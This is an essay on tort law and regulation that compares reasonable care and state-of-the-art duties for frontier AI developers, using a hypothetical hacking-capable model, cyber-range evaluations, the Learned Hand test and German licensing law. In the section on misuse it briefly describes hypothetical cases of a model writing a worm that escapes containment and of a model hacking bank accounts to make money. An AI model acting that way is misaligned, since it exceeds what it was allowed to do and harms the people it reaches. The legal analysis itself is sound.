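# Reasonable Care and State of the Art as Legal Standards for Frontier AI Safety

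## What the two standards ask of an AI developer

Reasonable care and the state of the art are two legal standards for how much safety work a company owes the people it might harm. Reasonable care means the precautions a sensible person in the company's position would take, given the likelihood and size of the harm and the cost of avoiding it. A state-of-the-art duty is stricter and requires the company to use the most advanced safety practice available, whether or not most of its industry does. Courts and regulators used both standards for machinery, medicines and nuclear power for decades before they had to consider frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

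In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill based on a standard of reasonable care, but the governor vetoed it. He signed a milder law in 2025, which the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. In Europe, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, uses the state of the art as its standard in many places.

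### A model that could help attack a power grid

Suppose a developer is a month away from releasing a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some of its staff worry that a criminal could use the model to break into a power grid's control systems and black out a city. Most of the developer's rivals check for this danger by giving every model the same set of hacking exercises and comparing the scores. One rival uses a better but much more expensive test, a simulated network called a cyber range, where the model must work step by step from an initial foothold to the controls. Using a cyber range would cost the developer $5 million and delay the release by four weeks.

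The company and the price are hypothetical, but the tests are real. Experts build them for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as ranges, which are sets of simulated machines, services and weaknesses that together form a chain of attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives results for two ranges: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the type of equipment that also runs power grids. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

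Fixed exercises are good for comparing models. But because they vary only the model, they can miss how a system will perform when its instructions, tools and surroundings change, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Ranges also have gaps. AISI's had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded grid. According to *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a Fudan University paper, nobody routinely tests frontier systems under realistic conditions because open, reproducible ranges are scarce. The paper presents an open set with 8 simulated company networks and 156 internal machines.

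Under a state-of-the-art duty, the developer has to run the range test or something at least as good. It cannot defend itself by showing that most of its rivals use only the exercises. It can still argue that the range is not the most advanced test, or that it had no way to get access to one. If the rule allows for proportionality, it can also argue that this model was not dangerous enough to require a range test.

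Under reasonable care, the answer is uncertain. The developer's lawyers would first argue that relying on the exercises can hardly be careless when nearly every competent company in the field does the same. The other side would first point to the blackout. A city without power for days can lose billions of dollars, and some people will die. Spending $5 million and four weeks on the range is small by comparison, provided the range has a fair chance of exposing a danger that the exercises miss. The argument depends mostly on that condition. If the model were barely stronger than ones anyone could already download, or if the developer let only a few vetted customers use it, a sensible company might well stick with the exercises.

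On these facts, both standards probably require the developer to use the range. They differ when the better test is only slightly better. A range that costs $5 million and reveals almost nothing new may still be the state of the art, but a reasonable company could decline to pay for it.

### Who can enforce them, and when

Tort law is the body of civil law that lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, usually for money. In the United States, state judges have made most of it, case by case. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that tort law applies broadly. Everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so a frontier developer owes it too, even without an AI statute.

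Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. In the grid case, a hospital that lost patients in the blackout would have to prove that the developer took too little care and that this caused the deaths. Causation would be hard to prove, because the hospital would need to show that the attacker used this model and not another, and that a range test would have led the developer to add safeguards that would have stopped the attack. Another difficulty is that someone else committed the crime. American courts now tend to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse only where the defendant could not have foreseen it, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that the industry's own public warnings make serious misuse look foreseeable. They expect states to disagree, as states have over gun manufacturers and mass shootings.

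Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that frontier AI could conceivably join the list, though courts rarely add to it. If it did, a court would not need to decide which test the developer should have run. The developer would owe damages even if it had used the best range in the world, and its reason for using one would be to reduce its damages by preventing blackouts.

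Product liability is the set of special rules for companies that make or sell defective products. Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* gives the traditional division into manufacturing defects, which are faults in making one copy; design defects, which are flaws in the design itself; and missing or inadequate warnings. Every copy of an AI model is the same file, so a complaint about a model would nearly always concern its design or its warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of rules, some of them close to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict. It is also unclear whether a model counts as a product, since American courts have mostly treated software as one only when it comes inside a physical object. However, AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI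 and Google, with claims in both negligence and product liability, that a federal judge allowed to go ahead.

Under regulation, a legislature or an agency writes the rule in advance, and public officials enforce it. A person can sue only after being injured, but officials can demand the test results before the model goes on sale and fine the developer for skipping the tests even if the model never harms anyone.

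Courts usually apply reasonable care after a harm, while regulators enforce a state-of-the-art duty before one. But a legislature can also write reasonable care into a statute for a regulator to enforce, and a plaintiff can use the breach of a regulation in a private lawsuit. In most American states, Ausness reports, a company that breaks an applicable safety regulation is negligent as a matter of law, whereas obeying the regulation is only some evidence of care. An American law that required state-of-the-art testing could therefore also set a minimum for reasonable care, and a developer that met the minimum could still be found negligent.

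### Three legal meanings of "state of the art"

The phrase "state of the art" causes confusion because lawyers give it conflicting meanings. Spradley (1983), in *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability*, counted at least six uses in American cases and commentary. Some courts meant the ordinary practice of the industry, others meant government standards, and others meant the outer limit of what anyone knew. For a frontier developer, the phrase's role in the case matters most, and it has three possible roles.

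The state of the art can be the basis of a legal duty. European data-protection and network-security laws require companies to take the state of the art into account when choosing security measures, but Schmitz notes in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that none of these laws defines the term. The vagueness is deliberate because, as Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains, technology develops faster than legislation, and a statute with a fixed list of technical requirements would soon be out of date. Such a duty demands more of the developer whenever somebody invents a better method.

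In an American product case, state-of-the-art evidence is proof of what people knew, or could feasibly build, when the company sold the product. The injured person proposes a safer design, and the manufacturer replies that nobody could have made it at the time. The Florida Senate's *State-of-the-art defense for products liability* (2023), a state statute, requires the judge or jury in a design case to consider scientific and technical knowledge at the time of manufacture, not the time of injury. In most of the cases that Ausness reviews, such evidence is one factor among several, so a manufacturer can prove that the safer design was not feasible and still lose.

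The state of the art can also be a complete defence. Under the development-risk defence, a European rule, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available.

State of the art can protect a developer both as evidence and as a defence, which is why a company might fight a state-of-the-art duty in a regulation and then plead the state of the art in court. If the blackout happens and the developer ran only the exercises, it has breached a state-of-the-art duty by not running the range. If it tries to show that no better test was feasible, the hospital's lawyers will call the rival that was running one. If it pleads that nobody could have discovered the danger, the rival can test the model in its range to check. The rival's investment has made the duty stricter and weakened both protections. Had no such range existed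 anywhere, the developer would have met the duty with the exercises and kept a decent argument on both the evidence and the defence.

Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, found that the effect of the American state-of-the-art defence on product safety depends on whether courts test for technological advancement or customary practice. If an AI developer can escape liability by following customary practice, it has little reason to be the first to adopt a new safety measure.

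### The ladder from custom to the limits of knowledge

These terms make more sense as rungs on a ladder, with the least demanding at the bottom.

| Rung | Meaning | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | What most firms in the industry in fact do | The fixed exercises |
| Best practice | The methods the industry accepts as the most effective | The range, once developers agree that it works best, even if many still do without it |
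| State of the art | The most advanced practice available, ahead of what the industry has accepted | The range, while one rival has it |
| Limits of scientific knowledge | Everything that anyone could know or discover at the time | A method in a research paper that nobody has yet turned into a working test |

The idea of a ladder comes largely from Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court's 1978 Kalkar decision on nuclear power placed the state of the art between two other levels. The lower level was the generally accepted rules of technology, which practitioners have tried and mostly agree on. The higher level was the state of science and technology, which in Schmitz's account includes the latest scientific knowledge even if no one can yet apply it.

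The definition of "state of the art" varies between rules. For machinery, *Standardization and the state of the art*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, quotes official EU guidance that a technique must be the most effective one, generally available on the market, and reasonable in cost for the machine and the danger. Manufacturers need not adopt anything still in development. A cyber range that one rival built for itself and will not share is therefore probably not yet the state of the art under this definition. Similarly, KAN's *The state of the art for hazardous substances at the workplace* says the state of the art is generally above normal industry practice but need not be the best solution conceivable. The EU code for AI models sets a higher standard, placing the state of the art at the "forefront of relevant research", beyond best practice, and a private range could well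 qualify. *AgentCyberRange* narrows the difference a little by giving any developer access to an open range, although its networks imitate companies and not power grids.

A method's classification also changes as it ages. Schmitz cites TeleTrust, a German IT-security association, which describes how a measure starts in research, becomes the state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into an accepted rule as it spreads, and finally drops out of use. In AI testing, this happens quickly. AISI already expects that ranges without defenders will soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. A developer that bought the rival's range this year to satisfy a state-of-the-art duty might need a different one next year.

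Reasonable care is the level of safety a sensible company would have chosen, which depends on the danger and the cost of reducing it. Often that level is industry custom, because a company that behaves like the rest of its trade is arguably behaving carefully. But sometimes custom is too low. Ausness describes *Hillrichs v. Avco*, an Iowa case about a man whose hand was caught in the rollers of a corn-picking machine. The manufacturer pointed out that no cornpicker on the market had an emergency stop. The injured man answered that one would have cost less than fifty dollars, and that printing presses, which also have rollers, already had them. He won on the part of his injury caused by not being able to stop the machine in time.

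Courts have required more than that. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about warnings on asbestos insulation, the manufacturers asked a federal appeals court to judge them by their industry's standard, but the court held them to the knowledge of an expert, as Widener Law recounts. It expected them to keep up with scientific discoveries, partly because it feared that whole industries would otherwise neglect research into their own hazards. *Borel* was a product case, but what a manufacturer ought to have known also matters in negligence law. A jury in the grid case could find that the exercises were enough, if the model added little to what attackers already had. It could also require the range, which is comparable to the cornpicker's emergency stop but much more expensive. Or it could decide that a frontier developer should have tested for ways past the defences that the range left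 out, if published research had shown by then how an attacker could do it.

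## How courts decide what reasonable care requires

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win damages for the blackout, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The hospital must show that each is more likely true than not, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*.

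Duty is usually easy to establish, because the general duty of care covers nearly everyone. However, a company generally has no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime unless the company actively increased the danger. The hospital would argue that releasing a capable hacking model increased the danger.

Breach means that the developer took too little care. A jury usually decides whether it did, and most of the trial would be about that question.

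Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness, and that the connection between them is not too remote or unforeseeable.

The damage requirement limits which losses people can sue over. Choi notes that bodily injury and property damage count, along with the medical bills and lost wages that follow from an injury, but that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss. A factory whose machines burned out could probably sue, but a shop that only lost three days of sales probably could not, so the developer might owe much less than the city lost. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability is unfair.

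### The Learned Hand test

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about a barge carrying flour. In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole near its bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless to leave it unattended.

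Judge Learned Hand's answer, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, was that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if it failed to take a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that P rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that B includes more than wages, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and the man had to go ashore sometimes. He decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, in a harbour that was unusually busy because of the war. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

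The AI policy group Fathom explains that courts still weigh the same three factors. A frontier developer might have to defend its choice on all three, even if no one in court does a numerical calculation.

Two refinements make the formula more useful for AI. A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so P should be how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Because a developer can nearly always do a little more, it should compare each additional precaution with the next lower level of safety rather than with doing nothing.

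### What the test requires at different stakes

Suppose a frontier developer is deciding how much to spend on making a model safe. Spending nothing leaves a 5 percent chance of a disaster, $50 million leaves a 2 percent chance, $120 million leaves 0.8 percent, and $400 million leaves 0.6 percent. The $400 million level is the state of the art. These numbers are invented.

| Step | Extra cost | Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected saving, $10 billion loss | Expected saving, $200 billion loss | Break-even loss |
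|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $50 million | $50 million | 3 points | $300 million | $6 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $50 million to $120 million | $70 million | 1.2 points | $120 million | $2.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $120 million to $400 million | $280 million | 0.2 points | $20 million | $400 million | $140 billion |

If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the first two steps are worth taking. The last step costs $280 million and saves only $20 million on average, so reasonable care does not require it, and the developer should stop at $120 million.

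The calculation should assess each increase in spending separately, because almost all of the safety programme's benefit comes from the first $120 million. If a plaintiff's lawyer instead compared the full $400 million with spending nothing, they could truthfully tell the jury that the whole programme would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, since it reduces the risk by 4.4 percentage points, which is worth $440 million.

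If the disaster would cost $200 billion, the last step prevents $400 million in expected harm. That exceeds the step's $280 million cost, so reasonable care requires it. The step breaks even if the disaster would cost $140 billion, which is $280 million divided by the 0.002 reduction in the disaster's probability.

A state-of-the-art duty with no exception for proportionality requires the $400 million in both cases. That is $280 million more than reasonable care requires when the loss is $10 billion, and the same amount when the loss is $200 billion. The two standards converge as the potential loss grows, so the choice between them should matter less if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

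How quickly they converge depends on numbers that nobody has. No existing test can distinguish a 0.8 percent chance of disaster from a 0.6 percent chance. If the last step reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.2, the break-even loss would double to $280 billion.

The same uncertainty limits how much new research reasonable care requires developers to use. Choi writes that a reasonable AI developer would not be expected to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. That fits the formula, because a plaintiff who cannot show that a new method reduces the risk has no benefit to weigh against its cost. So even when the stakes are very high, reasonable care probably extends only to methods that someone has shown to work.

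### When an industry's custom is too low

Because the probabilities are so hard to estimate, courts look at what other companies do. Custom reflects a lot of experience about which precautions are worth the money. But custom is not conclusive. A draft of the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, quoted in Peters (2024), describes customary practices as "probative but not determinative of reasonable care".

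Hand also wrote the opinion in the leading case, much of which Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had taken shelter after hearing radio forecasts of worsening weather, but these two had only the crew's private radios, which were broken. The tug owner pointed out that hardly anyone in the trade supplied radios, but Hand still held it liable. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end say what care requires.

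The decision was narrower than the rule lawyers usually cite it for, that a court can find a whole industry's practice negligent. Hand found "no custom at all" to override, because one towing line already supplied radios, and some tugs had them while others did not. He said that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least hold that they were right and the others too slack.

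The grid case is similar, because one rival runs a cyber range and the others do not. The developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that most of its rivals don't run one either. But it has a better argument about cost than the tug owner had, because a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, while the range is expensive and has known gaps.

In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State overrode a settled medical custom. Barbara Helling had been seeing the same eye doctors since 1959, but they first tested her for glaucoma in 1968, when she was 32 and had already lost most of her field of vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. A jury found for the doctors, but the court reversed that verdict and held them negligent as a matter of law, because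 the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

The court said that the one patient was entitled to the same protection as people over 40, and did not work out whether the testing was worth its cost. At $10 a test, a figure chosen only for illustration, finding one case would cost $250,000. That might be worth spending to save someone's sight, but that is not obvious. In a separate opinion, Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors' conduct negligence. They had done everything their profession prescribed, he wrote, and making them pay came close to strict liability.

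The decision was badly received, and in 1975 the state legislature passed a statute in response. A committee report said that the original bill would restore the earlier law. That bill referred to the skill and care that other members of the profession "practiced", but the final text said "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen*, another glaucoma case, Horowitz (1979) relied on that change to keep the rule, reasoning that eye doctors possessed the skill to do the extra tests even if they did not usually do them. The statute therefore still allowed what the court now called the "limited" *Helling* rule. Two dissenting judges thought that this flatly contradicted the legislature.

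*Helling* is weak support for the view that courts should routinely override custom. However, much of the resistance to it came from the special position of doctors. Peters quotes the tort scholar William Prosser, who described doctors as having a privilege that most other groups lack, that of setting their own legal standard by following their own practices. AI developers do not have that privilege now, so unless a court or legislature gives it to them, *The T.J. Hooper* is the better guide to their legal position.

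### Statutes, experts and the company's own documents

If the developer broke a safety statute, the hospital may not need to argue about custom. But the legislature must have designed the statute to protect victims from the sort of harm that occurred, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. In the grid case, a rule about testing for cyberattacks would probably qualify, but a rule about labelling AI-generated pictures would not.

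Otherwise, both sides need experts. In *Helling* the experts agreed about ordinary practice and about how rare the disease was, and the parties disputed only the legal consequence. Experts on frontier AI would disagree about much more, including how likely the exercises were to miss the danger and whether the range would have found it. Fathom worries about a juror having to decide whether a company acted reasonably when it chose its tests ten years earlier, in a young and messy field. By the time the verdict arrives, it may be useless to developers working with newer systems.

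That is a fair objection to relying on lawsuits alone, but a weaker one to using negligence as a standard. The jury must judge the decision by what a sensible company could have known at the time, and records from that time can help it do so.

A frontier developer's own records may be the most important ones, because what it knew could raise the standard of care it owed. Choi describes reasonable care as an objective standard. Courts judge a professional racing driver and a newly licensed teenager by the same rule, and a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common technique. But the standard also depends on the knowledge and skill of people in the defendant's position, so a court might expect an AI modeller to know what someone with a doctorate in machine learning knows. In *Helling*, the court noted that the doctors knew no more than other eye specialists, and implied that they would have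 owed a higher duty if they had known more.

Frontier developers have greater knowledge almost by definition, because each knows things about its own models that outsiders cannot. If an employee had written in an email that the exercises might be missing attacks on power grids, the hospital's lawyers would show it to the jury. The email would undermine any claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and if it mentioned the price of the range, it would also provide a figure for B. In the Character.AI lawsuit, Fathom reports, the judge let the negligence claim proceed because of an allegation that the developers had known of the risks.

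A company would take a risk by not writing such things down, or by not looking for the danger in the first place, because a court can also hold it to what it ought to have known, as happened to the asbestos manufacturers in *Borel*.

### Voluntary standards as evidence

Voluntary standards fall between binding statutes and mere custom. The most prominent American one for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023. NIST is a federal agency that publishes standards but does not regulate. It added a supplement on generative AI in 2024.

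Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that these documents already carry legal weight. Courts judge companies by reasonable practice, not just common practice, and a court would presumably regard NIST's recommendations as reasonable because the agency has a reputation for being even-handed and consulted widely on them. In 2023, leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House that named the framework as a place to develop shared standards. The companies have warned the public about catastrophic risks and promised to work on such standards, so they would struggle to call the standards excessive.

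Kierans and colleagues apply the argument to the 2024 supplement's suggestion that a developer devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Citing a 2024 review, they say that many frontier developers appeared to have no such plan, and conclude that those companies may already be breaching their duty of care.

The first part of this is convincing. Van der Merwe and colleagues also say that courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A jury could well ask why a company ignored advice it had publicly endorsed.

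The conclusion about halt plans is stronger than the evidence supports. A halt plan is one suggested action in a voluntary document, and NIST tells organisations to apply the framework "as best suits their needs". Kierans and colleagues cite *The T.J. Hooper* to show that reasonableness outranks custom, but the tug owner lost for failing to supply a specific, cheap device that would have delivered a specific warning. A missing halt plan matters in court only if a sensible plan would have stopped the release that led to the harm.

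### Choi's objection, and some replies

A more basic difficulty is that courts may have no agreed method to enforce. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, argues that software has never had one and that NIST's history shows why.

In 1965 Congress told the agency that is now NIST to develop uniform federal standards for computing. The agency produced 27 in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for states and counties, and 97 more in the next, some of them far more ambitious. It invested heavily in standards for the programming language COBOL, expecting it to dominate for years, but programmers preferred newer languages such as C. When it tried to standardise software testing, it could list the types of test, but its most concrete recommendation was that each vendor write its own testing plan. Nearly all of these standards have since been withdrawn.

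Choi thinks NIST learned from this failure. Under its modern frameworks, companies assess their own risks and choose their own precautions, so almost any company can claim to follow the frameworks without changing what it does. The Cybersecurity Framework, for example, sorts organisations into tiers, but two companies that call themselves "Tier 1" may have nothing measurable in common. Choi thinks a document cannot supply an objective standard of care if it does not require any particular conduct.

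Ohio passed a law in 2018 that shields businesses from data-breach lawsuits if they reasonably conform to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Choi doubts that such conformity proves anything about care. He also doubts the reverse argument, which Kierans and colleagues depend on, that ignoring NIST shows carelessness. He sees no clear evidence that companies have worse results when they don't follow these frameworks.

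His alternative is to consider treating developers more like doctors. Communications of the ACM explains that under a customary-care standard, the jury decides only whether the defendant followed practices that peers accept, and may not substitute its own view of what those peers should have done. Where a field has several schools of thought, following any accepted one is enough. In the grid case, the developer would probably win on breach if a respectable part of the industry relied on the fixed exercises, however little the range cost compared with a blackout.

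Choi offers one of the better replies himself in *AI Malpractice* (2024), which argues that deep learning differs from ordinary software in ways that should make experts more likely to agree. The techniques are fairly uniform, and elsewhere he adds that the community of developers is small. If experts settle on baseline practices, he says, courts can apply ordinary reasonable care to those practices and keep the professional standard for matters of judgement. For the immediate future he prefers strict liability, partly because society does not yet depend on AI services as it does on medicine or software. That reason weakens as more of the economy comes to rely on AI services.

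Other scholars see more agreement about software practices than Choi does. He cites work by Scott Shackelford and colleagues, who found that state laws on "reasonable" cybersecurity seem to be converging on NIST's framework combined with a list of 20 security controls. Jim Dempsey, a cybersecurity policy expert, told The Record that companies should be liable for flaws that reasonable coding practices would have avoided. The article describes one option, which is to set a deadline for adopting practices that eliminate whole categories of flaw and hold companies liable if they miss it. This would require agreement on a few bad practices, but not on the best way to write software. Choi accepts a version of this, since he wants somebody to compile a list of the worst practices in AI development.

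Litigation can also produce some of the missing knowledge. An article in Lawfare argues that lawsuits over reasonableness force the disclosure of information about how developers design and build software, which is otherwise expensive to get. It also concedes that an uncertain standard may make some companies too cautious, while others take the chance that they will escape liability.

The barge and tug cases suggest a further reply to Choi's objection. Hand decided that a tug should carry a radio without needing an agreed theory of seamanship. The hospital likewise has to identify only one precaution that was available, would have helped, and cost less than the risk it removed. It does not have to prove how a reasonable company builds an AI model from start to finish. Choi's objection is strong against treating compliance with a broad framework as proof of care, but much weaker against a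 claim about a single missing test.

Commentators also disagree about how much good it would do to hold developers to a professional standard of care. A Jotwell review of Choi's work suggests that the standard would strengthen people in the field who are pushing for better design, because their ethical principles could acquire legal force. Sharma (2025) argues that changing the standard would achieve little by itself. Doctors have self-governing institutions and a professional culture, and AI practice is unlikely to reform without something similar. Her argument seems right about customary care in particular, because a court that defers to a profession's customs needs some reason to think that the profession takes safety seriously.

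### Misuse by other people

Even a careless developer can escape liability if the harm was too remote from its carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which they find liability plausible. In the first, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in their containment. In the second, a user asks a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a criminal uses a poorly safeguarded model to build a worm that he could not have built without it.

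The first case is the simplest, since no outsider intervenes. In the second, the developer might argue that the model acted on its own and that nobody could have predicted what it did. Choi finds this unpersuasive. A company that releases a volatile system without proper controls is still responsible for that release, and it need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen, only the general nature of the injury.

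Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are less confident that existing law is adequate. They argue that when an AI system plans its own steps and launches further AI agents, its autonomy obscures what the humans could foresee and how their choices led to the harm. They propose that courts treat the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, using its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Courts would also draw a graph of causes to divide the blame between developers, deployers and users. This could help a court organise the evidence, but the court would still need something like Hand's test to decide how much safety architecture is enough.

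In the third case, as in the grid attack, the developer's best argument is that it could not have foreseen the crime. But Hand expected the barge owner to anticipate that others working in a hurried harbour might be careless, and Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable too. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability would struggle to claim that it had never considered hackers. Its defence is stronger if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour before the attack.

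Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over material their users post. Choi reports substantial doubts that it applies, because the AI system itself generates the output.

### Proving that more care would have prevented the harm

The hospital must still show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. In *Carroll Towing*, the court found that the attendant's absence did not cause the barges to break loose, because the men tying them up would have ignored his objections. But he would have noticed the leak and called for the pumps, so the court held the barge's owner partly responsible for the sinking and reduced what it could recover from the other companies by a third.

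A frontier developer could use the first half of that reasoning. It could argue that even if the range had exposed the danger, it would have released the model anyway, with the same safeguards. A jury is unlikely to find this argument attractive, but if true, it breaks the causal link between the missing test and the blackout. Some victims will never get as far as a dispute over causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

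The four-level example shows how hard the proof can be. Suppose the potential loss is $200 billion, so that reasonable care requires $400 million of safety spending, but the developer spends only $120 million. The chance of disaster is then 8 in 1,000, compared with 6 in 1,000 at $400 million. If a disaster happens, the chance that the extra spending would have prevented it is 2 in 8, or 25 percent, and the plaintiff needs more than 50 percent. If the developer had spent only $50 million, spending $120 million instead would have prevented 12 out of 20 disasters, or 60 percent, and the plaintiff would meet that threshold.

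When the stakes are high, the two standards call for about the same spending by the developer, but a private lawsuit may be unable to enforce the last and most expensive step, because the plaintiff must prove that leaving it out caused the harm. A regulator that requires the same step does not have to prove this.

More specific evidence could save the hospital's claim. If the developer's logs showed that the attacker had used the model to move from an initial foothold to the grid's controls by the same route tested on the range, the general odds would matter much less. The hospital would then need evidence that the developer would have acted on a failed test, such as a written policy of delaying any model that failed.

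## Laws that require the best available practice

Marburger (1981), a German specialist in technology law, argued in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* that the threat of damages could never secure enough safety by itself. A company that considers only its own costs stops making a product safer once the next measure would cost more than the damages it avoids. Marburger thought this would often be too early, because the company would be treating life and health as budget items.

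Legislators in several countries have required the best available technology instead of reasonable care. They disagree about what "best" and "available" mean, and some of their laws are hardly stricter than reasonable care.

### Germany's three tiers

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. This type of reactor produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A higher administrative court doubted that parliament could regulate such a dangerous reactor with such a vague standard.

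In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. The court preferred open wording to a fixed list, partly because officials can adjust precautions better than legislators can. To explain what the Act demanded, it compared the Act's wording with two weaker formulas used in German law.

The weakest standard, the generally accepted rules of technology, is fairly easy to apply because an official only has to find out what most practitioners think, but majority opinion lags behind the technology. Private standards bodies write most of these rules, according to *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in the German utilities journal energie | wasser-praxis. The law often presumes that a company complies if it follows them. A gas company can depart from its industry association's rules, but it must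 then prove that practitioners also accept its alternative.

Under the state of the art, an official can no longer rely on the majority view and has to decide which experts are right when they disagree, so public committees or agencies usually write the detailed rules. A method must still have been shown to work. *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (Heselhaus, 2023), a legal opinion for Switzerland's environment agency, concludes that German pollution law requires at least one successful use. The law does not settle whether use in a trial plant or a plant abroad is enough.

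Until 2001, the definition of "state of the art" in German pollution law left out cost, and a company could object only if the burden was so heavy that it violated the company's constitutional rights. An amendment that year, made to match EU law, required officials to consider whether a measure's cost was proportionate to its benefit. Many German scholars feared that this would weaken protection against pollution. Heselhaus doubts that much changed, because ministries had always listened to industry when they wrote the technical instructions that officials relied on.

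German courts can still be strict. In 2015 the Federal Administrative Court considered whether officials could require a chicken-fattening farm near houses to install equipment to clean its exhaust air. The technical instructions did not call for it on such farms. The court held that officials could go beyond even the state of the art, because airborne microbes threatened the neighbours' health. They could do so even though the farm might become unprofitable, since it could move and comparable new farms would have to take the same precautions.

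### When the necessary protection does not exist

The Atomic Energy Act sets the strictest standard, the "state of science and technology", which requires whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. The Constitutional Court added, in a passage quoted by Heselhaus, that the authority must refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build those precautions.

The two weaker formulas require only methods that already exist, so a company can always comply by copying another. The strictest, the Kalkar formula, requires as much protection as the danger makes necessary, which may be impossible to provide. Suppose tests on the cyber range show that a model can black out a city, and no known safeguard reliably prevents this. A developer with a state-of-the-art duty could install the best safeguards available and release the model, but under the Kalkar formula it would have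 to wait until somebody invented a better one.

*Constitution and Laws*, by Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), quotes the Federal Constitutional Court's test for licensing a plant. Officials may grant a license only if science and technology allow them to regard harm as "practically ruled out". Because human knowledge has limits, the court did not demand zero risk, and citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains. The court also said that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious.

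Marburger doubted part of this. Engineers can nearly always make a machine a little safer by spending more, so a duty limited only by human knowledge has practically no limit. He argued that cost is irrelevant when the danger is clear. In the grey zone between clear danger and acceptable risk, however, he thought a company should be able to stop adding protection when an accident is sufficiently unlikely and further protection would cost far more than it is worth.

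Heselhaus reads the decision more literally, as excluding economic feasibility. On his account, the legislature already weighed cost against risk when it reserved the formula for activities such as nuclear power, where the threat to life generally outweighs the operator's costs. The veto applies on either reading, because even Marburger would not accept a company's lack of money as an excuse for an obvious danger.

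Deciding which scientific findings count is a harder problem for AI. Marburger says that an outsider's findings count as much as the prevailing view, but only if experiments have tested them thoroughly. Without that condition, the strictest formula would depend on the least reliable knowledge and might permit more risk than the weaker ones. For frontier AI, the condition would exclude many new findings, since researchers without access to the model often cannot repeat the experiments.

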